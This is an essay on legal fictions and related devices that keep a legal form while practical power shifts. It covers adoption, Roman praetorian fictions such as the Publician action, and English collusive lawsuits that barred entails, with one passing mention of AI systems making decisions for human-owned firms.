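# Legal Fictions That Keep an Old Form While Power Moves Elsewhere

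## What a legal fiction is and how it can move power

A legal fiction is a statement that the law treats as true even though the people who use it know it is false. Once a court approves an adoption, for example, the law treats the child as the child of the adoptive parents, and many registries issue a new birth certificate naming them as the parents. Everyone concerned knows that the adoptive mother did not give birth to the child. But if she dies without a will and a cousin disputes the child's inheritance, proving that fact does not help the cousin. The wording of the rule that property passes to a person's children has not changed, but the rule now benefits someone it did not benefit before.

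An adoption also moves power. The authority to decide where the child lives, which school she attends and what medical treatment she has passes from the birth parents to the adopters, while the word "parent" stays in use. Lawyers have moved power over land, lawsuits, governments and companies in much the same way. The *form* is the title, office, procedure or wording that stays in place, and the *substance* is the practical power to decide, use, profit or exclude. When the two are separated, the *formal holder* is the person the law names as owner or officeholder, whoever decides in practice. The subject is current because of proposals to keep humans as the registered owners or directors of businesses in which AI systems make the decisions.

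### Maine's definition and Fuller's

Blackstone, Bentham, Maine and Fuller disagreed about whether the law should use fictions at all. To understand their disagreement, one has to know what they counted as a fiction, and the two definitions that later writers cite most often differ in scope.

Henry Maine's *Ancient Law* (1861), a history of early legal ideas, starts from the Roman term *fictio*. This was a false statement by the plaintiff that the court did not let the defendant deny, such as a foreigner's claim to be a Roman citizen. Maine widened the term to cover any assumption that "conceals, or affects to conceal" a change in a rule of law, "its letter remaining unchanged, its operation being modified".

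Adoption was one of Maine's own examples, and he found it hard to see how early societies could have developed without it. Where only birth into a family gives a person a place in it, a childless man can get an heir only if his neighbours agree to treat an outsider as his son. The rule that sons succeed their fathers stays the same but now covers adopted sons too. Modern adoption fits Maine's definition less well, because a legislature that passes an adoption statute changes the law openly, and he distinguished legislation from fiction on exactly that ground. Read strictly, his definition excludes modern adoption, though the new birth certificate is arguably a case of "affecting to conceal".

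The definition also covers much that involves no false statement of fact. Maine's main English example is case law. While a case is being argued, the judge and advocates assume that some existing rule covers it and that they need only find the rule. Once the judgment is out, they accept that the decision has changed the law. Maine thought the change escapes notice because lawyers seldom put the rule they draw from earlier cases into exact words, so they have no old text to compare with the new one.

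Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, published three articles on fictions in 1930–31. He defined a fiction as either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or "a false statement recognized as having utility" (quoted in Stern 2017, *The Ethics of Legal Fictions*). Neither version requires concealment. Both depend on the attitude of the people who use the statement, so Stern concludes that fictions are neither lies nor mistakes. Modern adoption fits this definition, since a registrar who records the adopters as parents knows how the child came to them. Fuller's first version does not cover a judge who sincerely believes that he only finds the law and never makes it. Fuller put that belief in a separate class of "jurisprudential" fictions. Del Mar (2013), in *Recovering legal fictions*, doubts that these should be called fictions, because what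 one theorist calls a fiction another defends as the truth.

It is harder to say whether "this is their child" is false at all. If the courts treat an adopted child as the adoptive parents' own for every purpose, the sentence correctly describes the child's legal position. Fuller raised this difficulty about the old common-law maxim that husband and wife are one person. In a passage that Stern quotes, he answered it by looking at what the courts did. They did not treat the couple as one person, so the maxim misdescribed their situation. The same test works for adoption. English law still forbids an adopted person to marry a birth brother or sister, so "their child" is true for inheritance but incomplete for marriage.

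### Presumptions, lies and shams

A narrower definition makes it easier to tell legal fictions from similar devices. *Fictions in Legal Reasoning* (Oza, 2022) takes one from the medieval commentators on Roman law. In this definition, a fiction is an assumption that the court knows to be false, that it still uses to reach its result, and that the parties may not disprove.

One of his examples is an English pickpocket convicted in 1598. The penalty was death, which most people thought far too harsh for a first offence. Clergymen escaped it because the church courts had jurisdiction over them, and the judges accepted an ability to read as proof that a man was a clergyman. The test was to read Psalm 51 from the Latin Bible. The prisoner knew this beforehand and learnt the psalm by heart. He recited it, the court pretended to be convinced, and he did not hang. A statute of 1351 had extended the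 privilege to "all manner of clerks", secular as well as religious, but on paper it still belonged only to clerks. Judges were thus sparing laymen whom the written rule condemned, without anyone having to amend it.

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, thought that cases like this involve no pretence. As Oza reconstructs his view, the real rule was that pickpockets hang unless they are clergymen, or laymen who can go through the motions of reading Psalm 51. Oza concedes that this rule accurately describes how the courts behaved, but replies that no court of the time would have recognised it as law, and that a legal system also includes the rules by which its own judges and lawyers reason. That reply seems right. It also gives a rough measure of how far form and substance have separated, which is the difference between the rule lawyers would state and the rule an outsider would write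 down after watching them.

A presumption, unlike a fiction, gives way to evidence. Luft (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, uses a classification by Leibniz to compare the two. A criminal court presumes that the defendant is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. Luft's example of a fiction is a rule that *deems* a child born outside marriage to be unrelated to its father. The rule is biologically false, and it stays in force whatever anyone proves. An irrebuttable presumption falls between the two, since evidence cannot displace it either. Del Mar distinguishes them on the ground that a presumption still involves some view about what probably happened, whereas someone using a fiction knows it is false.

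A rule can become a fiction without changing. American securities law requires investors who sue over a false statement to show that they relied on it. In class actions, courts came to presume reliance based on an economic theory about how markets absorb information. Del Mar reports Randy Gordon's finding that this presumption hardened over fifteen years in which no defendant rebutted it. Del Mar argues that the presumption would become a fiction if economists came to agree that the theory was false and courts kept the rule.

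A legal fiction differs from a lie in intention, since a liar wants to be believed. The judges who listened to Psalm 51 deceived nobody in the room. Knauer, in *Legal fictions and juristic truth*, reports Fuller's view that a fiction is dangerous only when people believe it, and that it becomes less dangerous as its users admit more openly that it is false.

In a sham transaction, the parties themselves pretend, in order to mislead someone outside the bargain, such as a creditor or a tax office. For example, they may sign a document recording a sale after agreeing privately that the seller will still own the goods. A court that discovers this disregards the document and applies the law to the real arrangement. Exposing a legal fiction has no such effect, because the court knew the truth all along.

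Some devices fall between the two. Del Mar (2015), in *Legal Fictions and Legal Change in the Common Law Tradition*, cites one from Islamic law, which forbids interest on loans. A man who needs money sells the lender his watch and at the same time agrees to buy it back later at a higher price. Some writers have called such arrangements bogus, while others have defended them as creative remedies. Much depends on whether the lender really owns the watch in the meantime. If he does, both sales are genuine, and the parties have used a lawful form for a purpose its makers did not foresee. Roman families did something similar when they staged three sales of a son to free him from his father's legal authority. Such transactions can be carried out without anyone saying anything false, yet they produce a result that the rule, on its face, did not offer.

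### Four devices that keep a form while power moves

This last group of cases suggests that falsehood is only one of several means. Four devices recur in the history of English law and related systems.

One kind of legal fiction is a false statement of fact that nobody may deny. It supplies the fact that triggers a rule. If a court accepts the false claim that a man is a clergyman, it applies the rules for clergymen to him and so reaches a new result with an old rule. In England before the reforms of the nineteenth century, according to Klerman's *Legal Fictions as Strategic Instruments*, plaintiffs in nearly every case alleged untrue facts and judges stopped defendants from contesting them. Most property cases rested on leases that had never existed, and most contract cases on promises that nobody had made.

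Another device, the trust, splits ownership between two people. The trustee owns the property at law, and the beneficial owner is entitled to its profit and use. Gwilliam, in *Legal Fictions*, calls the trust the most important fiction that Equity produced (Equity being the body of rules that the English Chancellors built up beside the common law). That label is doubtful, because the trustee's ownership is real enough for him to sell the property and sue trespassers, and courts openly enforce the beneficiary's rights against him. Maine classed Equity apart from fiction because it interfered openly with the older law. The word "owner" can mislead, though, because a stranger may assume it covers everything that ownership usually brings.

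Gwilliam's other example about property fits better. Under the feudal doctrine that New Zealand inherited from England, the Crown owns all land absolutely and everyone else holds an estate under it. In practice, landowners do as they like within the limits of statute and their own contracts. The only practical trace Gwilliam found of the Crown's ownership was in the wording of New Zealand statutes, under which the Crown did not "purchase" land from its subjects but made a "compulsory acquisition" and paid "compensation". The Crown's title to other people's land comes close to what lawyers call a *bare title*, which is ownership without the right to use the property, profit from it or make decisions about it.

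A constitutional convention, the third of the devices, leaves a legal power with its holder but governs how the holder uses it. Officeholders treat the convention as binding, but courts do not enforce it. A British bill becomes an Act of Parliament only when the monarch assents, and in law the monarch may refuse, but by convention does not. An official record that the King has assented to a bill is true, but a foreigner who read only that record would get the wrong idea of who governs the country.

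The remaining device is the artificial legal person. A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and the most common artificial one is a company. Shareholders are still called the company's owners, but the company itself owns the factory and its directors decide what to do with it. Writers have disagreed for centuries about whether this "person" is a fiction. Pope Innocent IV spoke of a *persona ficta*, and Luft proposes that a sentence such as "the foundation has legal capacity as a person" is shorthand for a longer, true sentence that begins "according to a fiction". Del Mar prefers the word "virtual", arguing that someone who calls a company a person is knowingly stretching a concept, without the awareness of asserting something false that marks the procedural fictions. Del Mar's view is more convincing, at least under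 the definition that Oza uses, because no litigant tries to prove that a company is not a human being and no judge has to forbid such proof.

Strictly speaking, then, only a false statement that cannot be denied is a fiction. This report covers the other devices too because they produce the effect Maine described. He wrote that an old rule may stay in the system as "a mere shell" while a new rule operates under its cover, and that people then disagree about where the working rule belongs. Titles and offices can also become shells, without anyone saying anything false.

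This limits Fuller's remedy of candour, which works when the danger of a fiction is that people believe it but does much less when every statement is accurate. A shareholder may fully understand that the directors run the company and still be no better placed to run it herself. Knauer makes a related point when she objects to scholars who describe slavery as a legal fiction. Slavery was a legal system that brutalised millions, and calling it a fiction overlooks the law's power to make its categories real. She adds to Fuller's warning by arguing that a fiction also becomes dangerous when people ignore this power.

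### Questions to ask of each case

Since truth and falsehood do not settle what a device did, it is better to follow the power. Five questions do most of the work:

- What stayed on paper?
- What power moved, and to whom?
- Who lost by it?
- Who knew?
- Did the formal holder have a *power to take back*, that is, a legal ability to recover the substance, for example by dismissing whoever exercised it?

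The questions can be applied to the maxim that husband and wife are one person. The unity that stayed on paper sounds even-handed. Blackstone's explanation, which Stern quotes, was less even-handed, because it said that during marriage the woman's legal existence "is suspended", or at least merges into her husband's. Henry Finch, writing in the early seventeenth century, gave an example of how power moved. If someone promised a wife something in return for an act by her husband, and the husband came home, agreed and did it, he could plead in court that the promise was made to himself.

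The legal unity of husband and wife gave him control of her legal capacity. Every lawyer knew this unity was a fiction, but that did not help her. Fuller could still call the maxim misleading in the twentieth century, because the courts had never applied it as a true unity. Her legal existence was suspended for as long as the marriage lasted, and she had no legal way to recover it herself. If she outlived her husband, she regained it when he died.

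## How Roman praetors gave rights that the old civil law denied

Maine took the word *fictio* from Roman court procedure. The wording of several Roman fictions survives, mostly in the *Institutes*, a textbook that the jurist Gaius wrote in the middle of the second century AD. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian's compilers discarded or rewrote rules that had fallen out of use, and little of the old procedure survived their work. Brewminate's *An Outline of Roman Civil Procedure* explains that a copy of Gaius, which scholars discovered in the early nineteenth century, partly filled the gap.

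The fourth book of *The Institutes of Gaius* is about lawsuits, and part of it concerns people who had a fair case but no claim under the civil law. Gaius uses "civil law" to mean the law that a people makes for itself, not the opposite of criminal law. At Rome it included the statutes going back to the Twelve Tables of the fifth century BC. The praetor, the magistrate who dealt with these people, could not repeal any of it, but he could decide which lawsuits went ahead during his year in office, and on what terms.

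### The edict and the formula

The urban praetor, a politician elected for one year, was the main judicial magistrate in Rome. He published an edict setting out the remedies he would grant. Eberle (2023), in *The Edicts of the Praetors*, describes black letters on whitened boards, with red headings and first-person clauses such as "I will give" and "I will order". According to Seneca, in the first century AD men with legal knowledge sat beside the boards waiting for clients.

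Plaintiffs once had to recite set words that followed the statute. Poste (1904), in *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, translates Gaius's example of a man who sued another for cutting down his vines and lost because he said "vines" when the Twelve Tables used the word "trees". Romans came to dislike a system in which the smallest mistake lost the case, and a series of statutes replaced almost all of it with written formulas.

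A formula was a short instruction from the praetor to a *iudex*, a private citizen who heard the evidence and gave judgment. In the simplest kind, the praetor appointed the judge and told him to condemn the defendant, Numerius Negidius, to pay the plaintiff, Aulus Agerius, 10,000 sesterces if it appeared that Numerius ought to pay that sum, and otherwise to absolve him. Both were stock names. A judge who awarded more or less than the stated sum became liable himself.

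The praetor could also add conditions. The Ames Foundation's *Procedure*, a collection of Roman legal texts with translations, includes a sample claim for 10,000 sesterces with two conditions. Numerius must pay only if the parties had not agreed to put off the claim for a year, but that defence fails if he acted fraudulently. Lawyers called the defendant's condition an *exceptio* and the plaintiff's answer to it a *replicatio*, and each could defeat the clause before it.

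The judge therefore decided only the question the praetor had set. In many formulas, that question was whether something was true under the civil law, for example whether a slave belonged to Aulus "by the law of the Quirites", an old name for the Roman people. Lawyers call this kind of ownership *Quiritary*. If Aulus was not the Quiritary owner, an honest judge had to find against him, whatever the praetor thought of the case.

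A praetor could grant a right the civil law denied by leaving the civil law out of the question he put to the judge. Gaius gives a formula in which the praetor asks only whether Aulus deposited a silver table with Numerius and whether Numerius fraudulently failed to return it. If so, the judge orders Numerius to pay what the table is worth. Another way was to keep the civil-law question but tell the judge to assume something untrue. Gaius calls these clauses fictions, and the best known of them helped buyers.

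### A slave delivered without the ceremony

Some kinds of property could change hands only by a formal act. Poste's translation of Gaius's second book lists slaves, land and houses in Italy, and animals used to pull or carry loads, such as oxen, horses, mules and asses. Elephants and camels did not count, though some people used them for the same work, because nobody at Rome had heard of them when the category arose. For clothes, gold or silver, simple delivery was enough.

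The usual formal act was *mancipatio*. The buyer of a slave took hold of him in front of at least five adult Roman citizens and a sixth who held bronze scales. He declared that the man was his by the law of the Quirites, struck the scales with a piece of bronze and handed the bronze to the seller as a token price. Gaius called this an imaginary sale. The parties could instead stage a lawsuit. The buyer claimed the slave before a magistrate, the seller said nothing, and the magistrate awarded the slave to the buyer. Gaius reports that almost everyone preferred *mancipatio* because they could do it among friends, without going to a praetor.

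Suppose that Aulus pays Titius for a slave, and Titius hands the slave over without the ceremony of *mancipatio*. Under the civil law, Titius remains the owner until Aulus has held the slave for a year (two years for land) and becomes the owner by *usucapio*. Gaius thought the rule existed so that ownership would not be uncertain for long, and that a year or two gave the previous owner ample time to look after his property. Diaz-Bautista Cremades points out in *Actio Publiciana and Mancipatio* that the ceremony needed the seller's cooperation, so a seller who skipped it, carelessly or on purpose, could take the price and stay the owner in the meantime.

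Titius might try to exploit this by suing for the slave after three months, since he can truthfully claim to be the Quiritary owner. The praetor therefore lets Aulus plead in defence that Titius sold and delivered the slave. If Titius answers that he is still the owner, Aulus can reply that it is fraudulent to rely on that title after selling. Titius then loses without anyone having to assume anything false.

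Aulus was worse off if he lost the slave. If a stranger took the slave by force, the praetor would order the stranger to return the slave, but only if Aulus applied within a year. After that, or if the stranger claimed title of his own, Aulus would have to sue as owner, and he was not yet the owner.

The praetor responded with the *actio Publiciana*, or Publician action. Under its formula, the judge had to assume that Aulus had possessed for a year the slave he had bought and received, even if the actual time was only three months. If the slave would then be his by the law of the Quirites, the judge was to condemn the defendant.

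Under the formula, the judge assumed only that the missing time had passed. Aulus still had to show that the slave had been delivered for a proper reason, such as a sale, that he had received the slave in good faith, and that a year would have been enough to make him the owner. The Twelve Tables did not allow anyone, even an innocent buyer, to acquire stolen goods by possession. If the slave had been stolen before Titius sold him, a full year of possession would not have made Aulus the owner, so the fiction did not help him. The jurist Ulpian, whom Diaz-Bautista Cremades quotes, therefore denied the action for stolen things and runaway slaves.

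If Aulus won, the judge could not order anyone to hand over the slave, because Gaius says that every condemnation under the formula system was for a sum of money. But the defendant had a reason to return him. In the specimen claim to ownership that the Ames Foundation prints, the judge condemns the defendant to pay the thing's value only if he has not restored it. Gaius's quotation of the Publician formula stops before this clause, but the formula copied the ordinary claim, so a defendant could probably avoid paying by giving the slave back.

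The defendant might also be the Quiritary owner, and then the result depended on whether he had sold the slave to Aulus. If Titius had taken the slave back, he could plead his title, but Aulus would answer "you sold him and delivered him to me", and Titius had no reply. If Titius had never owned the slave and the real owner, Seius, now had him, Seius could plead his title and keep the slave, since he had sold nothing to Aulus. According to the jurist Neratius, the action was meant to let a good-faith buyer keep what he had bought in preference to others, not to take things from their owners.

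### Two owners of one slave

Once Aulus could win in court against both strangers and Titius, it was hard to say who owned the slave. Gaius answered that both Aulus and Titius did. Foreigners, he wrote, had only one kind of ownership, and the Romans had once been the same: a man was either the Quiritary owner or not an owner at all. Later they split ownership in two. When a seller merely delivered something that needed the ceremony, he kept the Quiritary title, and the buyer got what Poste translates as "bonitary" ownership, from the Latin for having a thing among one's goods. The buyer gained the Quiritary title as well when his year of possession was up.

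Gaius's account shows that Roman ownership could be divided. For up to a year in the case of a slave, or two in the case of land, one person was the owner under civil law while another had the use of the property. *What Roman Antiquity Had to Offer* reports that modern textbooks tend to present Roman ownership as absolute and undivided.

Titius was left with little more than bare title. Gaius says in his first book that a man with only the bare Quiritary right to a slave does not have the slave in his power. Titius could still complete the ceremony and make Aulus full owner at once. In principle he could also sue a stranger who had got hold of the slave, since the stranger could not rely on the sale to Aulus. But if Titius recovered the slave, Aulus could bring the Publician action against him. Titius had already been paid and had no power to take back what he had sold.

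One of the rights that Titius kept did matter, mainly to a slave woman whom Aulus freed during the year. She became free but had only the lesser status of a Latin, because a freed slave could become a Roman citizen only if the master who freed her held the Quiritary title. Gaius adds that her property belonged to Aulus, while guardianship over her went to Titius. The split harmed her more than it harmed Titius, though she had taken no part in the sale.

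### Heirs, bankrupts and foreigners

The fiction of heirship dealt with a similar gap in the law of succession. When a Roman died without a will, the Twelve Tables put the children still under his authority first in line. A son whose father had released him by the three staged sales was no longer one of them. The praetor thought this unfair and allowed such a son to apply for possession of the estate. But the praetor could not make him an heir, so if the father had lent someone 10,000 sesterces, the son had no claim to repayment under the civil law.

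The praetor avoided this problem with the formula in Gaius's section 34. The judge was to suppose that Aulus was heir to the dead man, Lucius Titius, and to decide whether the debtor would then have to pay him. The same clause worked for claims to the dead man's land. This let the son use every claim an heir could, while the list of heirs in the Twelve Tables stayed the same. A brother who had remained under his father's authority now had to share an estate that the civil law would have given to him alone.

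Gaius's next example is a man who bought a bankrupt's whole estate and wanted to collect the debts owed to it. He could sue under the same fiction of being heir, or use a formula without a fiction, devised by the praetor Publius Rutilius. Under that formula, the judge decided whether the debtor owed the money to the bankrupt and, if so, condemned him to pay the purchaser. Gaius treats both as ordinary practice. The praetor could evidently reach the same result with or without a fiction.

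Another fiction protected creditors when a change of family status wiped out a person's debts under the civil law. A man who had been his own master and let another man adopt him no longer owed his earlier debts, and neither did a woman who underwent a ceremonial sale that Gaius calls *coemptio*. The praetor told the judge to suppose that the change had never happened, so that, as Gaius explains, nobody could destroy a creditor's right by their own act.

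The best-known fiction in this group treated a foreigner as a citizen for the length of a lawsuit. Roman statutes on theft and damage to property applied to Romans. In Gaius's example, Lucius Titius accuses Dio, the son of Hermaeus, of stealing a golden cup or helping someone else steal it. The judge must decide whether Dio did it and whether he would have to pay the penalty for theft if he were a Roman citizen. Dio must pay if the answer to both is yes. The same fiction let a foreigner sue a Roman thief. Gaius limits the fiction to cases where it is fair to extend the action to foreigners.

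Gaius's text does not quite match Maine's picture of a plaintiff making a false claim. The words are a conditional part of the praetor's instruction. Nobody asserts that Dio is a citizen, and the formula makes clear that he is not, so nothing is hidden. It still counts as a fiction under the medieval definition that Oza uses.

Dio stayed a foreigner in every other respect, but he could no longer argue that a Roman statute did not apply to him. The ancient historian Clifford Ando, writing on Rorotoko, explains that a Roman governor judging a dispute between foreigners could likewise treat them as citizens so that a rule written for Romans would apply. Some statutes went further. In passages that michaelgheller quotes in *Clifford Ando on Sovereignty and Territoriality in Republican Rome*, Ando describes laws that required foreigners living in foreign towns to conduct their legal affairs as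 if they were Romans living at Rome. He argues that these fictions, more than the one in Gaius, made a single legal territory out of places that were formally still alien. On that reading, the fictions shifted more than the power to sue a thief, because a town that settled its disputes by Roman procedure had given up some control over its own law, even though its legal status had not changed.

### Whether the praetor completed the civil law or displaced it

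The jurist Papinian, writing around AD 200, said that praetors had introduced their law to help, supplement or correct the civil law. Correcting the law is different from helping or supplementing it, and Gaius's examples include all three.

The fictions mostly supplement the civil law. In each, the judge still applies the civil-law rule but changes one of the facts. If the rule itself would defeat the claimant, as it does with a stolen slave, the fiction does not help him. The real owner also defeats the Publician action unless he sold the thing himself. The plea that Titius had sold and delivered the slave left him with an empty title. That plea was true, so the part of the scheme that did most to displace the civil law contained no fiction.

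Over a longer period, the two protections may together have ended the ceremony. A buyer who took simple delivery could recover the slave from a stranger and keep him if the seller tried to take him back, so he had little reason to gather six witnesses. Diaz-Bautista Cremades suggests that the Publician action helped *mancipatio* to disappear, and he expects that the process was slow. He also cites the historian Varela Gil, who accepts that the praetor's protection played some part but gives more weight to other causes: the emperor Caracalla's grant of citizenship to the empire's inhabitants in 212, Diocletian's reform of the administration about a century later, and the spread of written documents. Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, because Justinian's compilers, who also abolished the empty Quiritary title, removed references to the ceremony from the older texts they collected.

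Fuller, quoted by Del Mar, doubted that a judge who could state a new rule plainly ever gained much from a fiction. The Roman evidence partly supports him, since Rutilius's formula and the one about the silver table used no fiction. But a plain rule for Aulus would have had to specify which goods it covered, which sales counted and what happened if the slave was stolen. The praetor could leave all of that to the existing law by telling the judge to assume that Aulus had possessed the slave for a year.

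Historians also disagree about who was changing the law. Cunningham (2018), in *Law, rhetoric, and science*, argues that the law grew out of advocates' arguments, which drew on ideas that Romans shared, such as fairness. The usual account gives a larger role to legal experts, who supposedly preserved the edict's text from one praetor to the next while the politicians signed it. Eberle found no direct evidence for this. Her main sources, Cicero's letters and speeches, show magistrates choosing clauses from earlier edicts, writing new ones and listening to people the clauses would affect. In 73 BC, a claimant seeking to recover property taken by force had to prove malicious intent as well as force, but four years later force alone was enough.

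Not every new clause was fair. Gaius Verres, praetor in 74 BC, widened a statute that restricted women's inheritance from men in the richest census class, so that it also covered men who were rich enough for that class but had not been registered in any census. The daughter of Publius Annius therefore could not inherit from her father, and his fortune went to a man named Lucius Annius. Cicero, who later prosecuted Verres for corruption, claimed that Verres had sold his edict to the highest bidders, though a prosecutor's claims need some discounting. But Eberle notes that Cicero did not attack Verres merely for writing new clauses, which suggests that his audience expected praetors to do so. No praetor in the years that followed copied the clause.

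The rights of buyers like Aulus also came from an annual promise, which in theory the next praetor could leave out. A law of 67 BC probably obliged each praetor to keep to his own edict during the year, but it did not bind his successor. Bruce Frier thinks the text of the edict had in practice settled by the middle of the first century BC, whereas Eberle thinks praetors went on altering it well into the next century. Most scholars agree that it became fixed under the emperor Hadrian in the 130s AD, so by the time Gaius wrote, a praetor could no longer withdraw the protection or invent remedies of his own. According to Eberle, Filippo Cancelli denies that the edict ever became a code.

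The date of the Publician action is uncertain. Most scholars credit it to Quintus Publicius, praetor in 67 BC. But Diaz-Bautista Cremades notes that the first known references come from Neratius, more than a century later, and that Cicero never mentions it, though he wrote a good deal about lawsuits. Some scholars therefore date it to the first century AD.

Scholars also dispute its original purpose. In the edict as Justinian's compilers preserved it, the clause covers a thing delivered by someone who was not the owner, and does not mention a missing ceremony. Many scholars assume that the compilers removed a reference to the ceremony. Diaz-Bautista Cremades thinks it possible that the ceremony no longer mattered by Ulpian's time, in the early third century, and that Ulpian had no reason to discuss it. Gaius's example leaves the question open, because he says that someone sold and delivered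 the slave to Aulus but not whether the seller owned him.

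## How collusive lawsuits turned entailed land into freely saleable land

English landowners transferred land by staged lawsuits, much as Romans had transferred slaves. The most elaborate kind, the common recovery, let an owner sell entailed land despite a statute of 1285 that forbade the sale. For nearly four centuries judges gave judgment in these suits, knowing that both sides had arranged them, until the Fines and Recoveries Act 1833 replaced them with a simple deed. Unlike the Publician action, which had left the Roman rule about stolen goods in force, the common recovery left almost nothing of the 1285 ban.

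### What the statute of 1285 protected

In medieval England a father might give land to his daughter and her husband "and the heirs of their bodies", meaning their direct descendants. If that line died out, the land was to return to him or his heirs. *The Statute of Westminster the Second (De Donis Conditionalibus) 1285* begins with the complaints of people who had made such gifts that couples treated the condition as met as soon as they had a child, and sold the land. The child lost the inheritance, and if the line later died out, the giver got nothing back.

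Edward I and his Parliament ordered that the giver's wishes, as expressed in the deed, should prevail. People who received land on these terms "shall have no Power to aliene [transfer] the Land so given". After their death it went to their descendants, or back to the giver or his heirs if no descendants remained. If a widow remarried, her second husband and his children took nothing when she died. The rule covered only future gifts. To prevent one form of evasion, Parliament also declared void any *fine* (a kind of arranged lawsuit, described below) that a holder used to transfer the land.

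Lawyers called the statute *De donis* and described land held under it as *entailed*, or held in *fee tail*. Entailed land must descend to the holder's direct descendants, so he cannot sell it outright. Land in *fee simple*, the fullest ownership in English law, can be sold or left by will. Many deeds also named someone to take the land if the first line failed, such as a younger brother and his descendants. The land would therefore pass first to the holder's own descendants and then, if they died out, to the later beneficiaries, meaning the relatives next in line and, last of all, the giver's heirs.

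The statute set no limit on how long an entail could last. In 1312 William Bereford, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, said that the drafter had meant the restriction to stop at the fourth degree of descent and had carelessly left this out. By the fifteenth century judges were treating entails as perpetual. Blackstone, writing in the eighteenth century, said that buyers lost land when somebody produced an old entail they had never heard of, and that farmers lost their leases and creditors their money when the holder died. He thought Parliament had been unlikely to repeal the statute, because the nobility valued a rule under which a traitor's entailed land went to his family after his death instead of to the king.

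### The White estate in 1817

By the nineteenth century, getting round the statute was routine. Sir Thomas Woollaston White, a baronet, held entailed land at East Markham and Tuxford in Nottinghamshire, and in 1817 he arranged to have it sold. The University of Nottingham's *Common Recovery* prints the full court record and describes the accompanying deeds.

On 8 April White conveyed the land to James Hall so that Hall could be sued for it. Lawyers called a person in Hall's position the "tenant to the praecipe", after the opening word of the writ he was about to receive. The article *Recovery* in the fourth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which follows Blackstone closely, explains that a claim to land worked only against the person who really held the freehold, so a recovery against anyone else was void. The conveyance to Hall therefore had to be real, even though the suit was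 staged. The deed also set out the purpose of the lawsuit and who would own the land afterwards.

Thomas Ward Denison then sued Hall in the Court of Common Pleas at Westminster. He claimed twenty houses, ten gardens, 405 acres of arable land, 405 of meadow and 405 of pasture, with rights to graze cattle and cut turf on the commons. The three identical acreages look like a formula rather than a survey, and recoveries usually described the property only vaguely. Denison alleged that he had once owned the property, that a man called Hugh Hunt had thrown him out within the past thirty years, and that Hall's possession derived from that wrong. Hunt did not exist, and Denison had never owned the land.

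Hall answered that White had guaranteed his title and asked the court to summon White to defend it, without arguing about Hunt. This was the first of the two "vouchers" (callings) that give the double voucher its name. White appeared through his attorney, John Brownley, and accepted responsibility for defending the title, so Denison repeated his claim against White.

White now called on George Humphrys, who was present in court, to guarantee his title, as Hall had called on him, and Humphrys accepted. The court crier usually played this part, known as the common vouchee, sometimes under an invented name such as Moses Mills, Thomas Cut or Ralph May. Denison made his claim for the third time. Humphrys replied that Hunt had never thrown Denison out, which was true, though the other statements about Hunt were false. He offered to have the question tried.

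Denison asked leave to "imparl", that is, to talk with Humphrys in private. The two men went out and Denison came back alone. Humphrys did not answer when an officer called him, and the judges held that he had left in contempt of court and defaulted. They gave three judgments:

- Denison was to recover the land from Hall.
- Hall was to have land of equal value from White.
- White was to have land of equal value from Humphrys.

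They also declared Humphrys "in mercy", which in theory exposed him to a penalty. The sheriff of Nottinghamshire, Thomas Blackborne, reported that he had put Denison in possession on 22 May, just over six weeks after White's deed to Hall.

Denison now held the land in fee simple, but under the April deed it was to "enure to", or belong to, Henry Gally Knight and Francis Ferrand Foljambe, in trust for sale. The Duke of Newcastle eventually bought it. If White had wanted to keep the land and only free it from the entail, the deed could have returned it to him.

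### Why White's heirs had no claim

White's descendants lost their rights because of the land that Humphrys owed, though none of the three judgments declared the loss. Under the medieval law of warranty, a person who guaranteed a title and failed to defend it had to hand over land of equal value. If the lost land was entailed, the replacement fell under the same entail and went to the same heirs. The judges therefore reasoned that the heirs lost nothing when Denison took the land in Nottinghamshire, since they would receive an equivalent estate through Humphrys. Humphrys had no land, but in law he might one day acquire some, a possibility that *Recovery* calls "a very improbable one".

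This is a fiction even in Oza's strict sense, since the court knew that the compensation was worthless but did not let an heir object that the crier was poor. The pretence that the compensation was real also explains why a guarantor had to appear in court and then default. If White had failed to defend the suit, his heirs could have reopened it after his death. Because he called a guarantor who defended the title and then defaulted, the heirs had their own right against the guarantor, and the judges could treat Denison's victory as final.

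The explanation fits the later beneficiaries less well, since it was harder to say that land owed to White would one day reach each of them. *Recovery* cites the conveyancer Pigott for the view that judges showed some cunning in finding other reasons. One was that the recovery transferred the entail to the claimant rather than destroying it, and that the entail would then last for ever. The later beneficiaries could take the land only when the entail ended, so their turn would never come. On this reasoning, an entail that named only White's family could continue in a buyer's hands after the whole family had died out.

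By the later eighteenth century, courts no longer needed either argument and regarded a recovery as the formal method by which the holder of an entail sold land. Kelsen would have said that this had always been the real rule, and by then even lawyers were saying so. Yet the old statute remained in force, and anyone who read it would have concluded that White had no power to sell.

His heirs still had some chance of inheriting. A recovery needed a holder of full age, and it could take place only while the courts were sitting. The gaps between legal terms sometimes lasted nearly five months, and a holder who died in one of them left the entail intact. A bankrupt's heirs had lost even that chance, because an Act of James I let the commissioners who dealt with his property sell his entailed land by a registered deed, without a lawsuit.

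### The fine, and whom it bound

The fine was an older and much simpler lawsuit. The University of Nottingham's *Final Concord* describes how it worked. The buyer claimed in court that the land was already his, and the seller admitted it. The buyer agreed to pay for the admission. A clerk wrote the agreement three times on one sheet of parchment and cut the copies apart along wavy lines, so that anyone could later check that they fitted together. Each party kept a copy, and the court kept the bottom one, called the "foot of fine".

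The sum in the record need not match the real price. In 1537 John Babington mortgaged two Nottinghamshire manors to Sir William Holles for £300. The fine that confirmed Holles's title to one of them the following January records a payment of £400 to Babington and his wife Senche. The couple gave up the manor for themselves and for Senche's heirs, not John's, which suggests that the property was hers.

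A fine bound the parties and those whose rights came through them, so it worked only partly against an entail. *De donis* had declared fines of entailed land void. A statute of 1489 gave new force to fines that the court had read out publicly over several terms. These bound the parties, everyone who claimed through them, and strangers who made no claim within five years. An Act of 1540 removed any doubt that a fine by the holder of an entail barred his descendants, who inherited through him. In an early law report on case.law, a speaker takes this for granted, treating a man who had levied a fine for his own benefit as having barred the entail and as holding in fee from then on.

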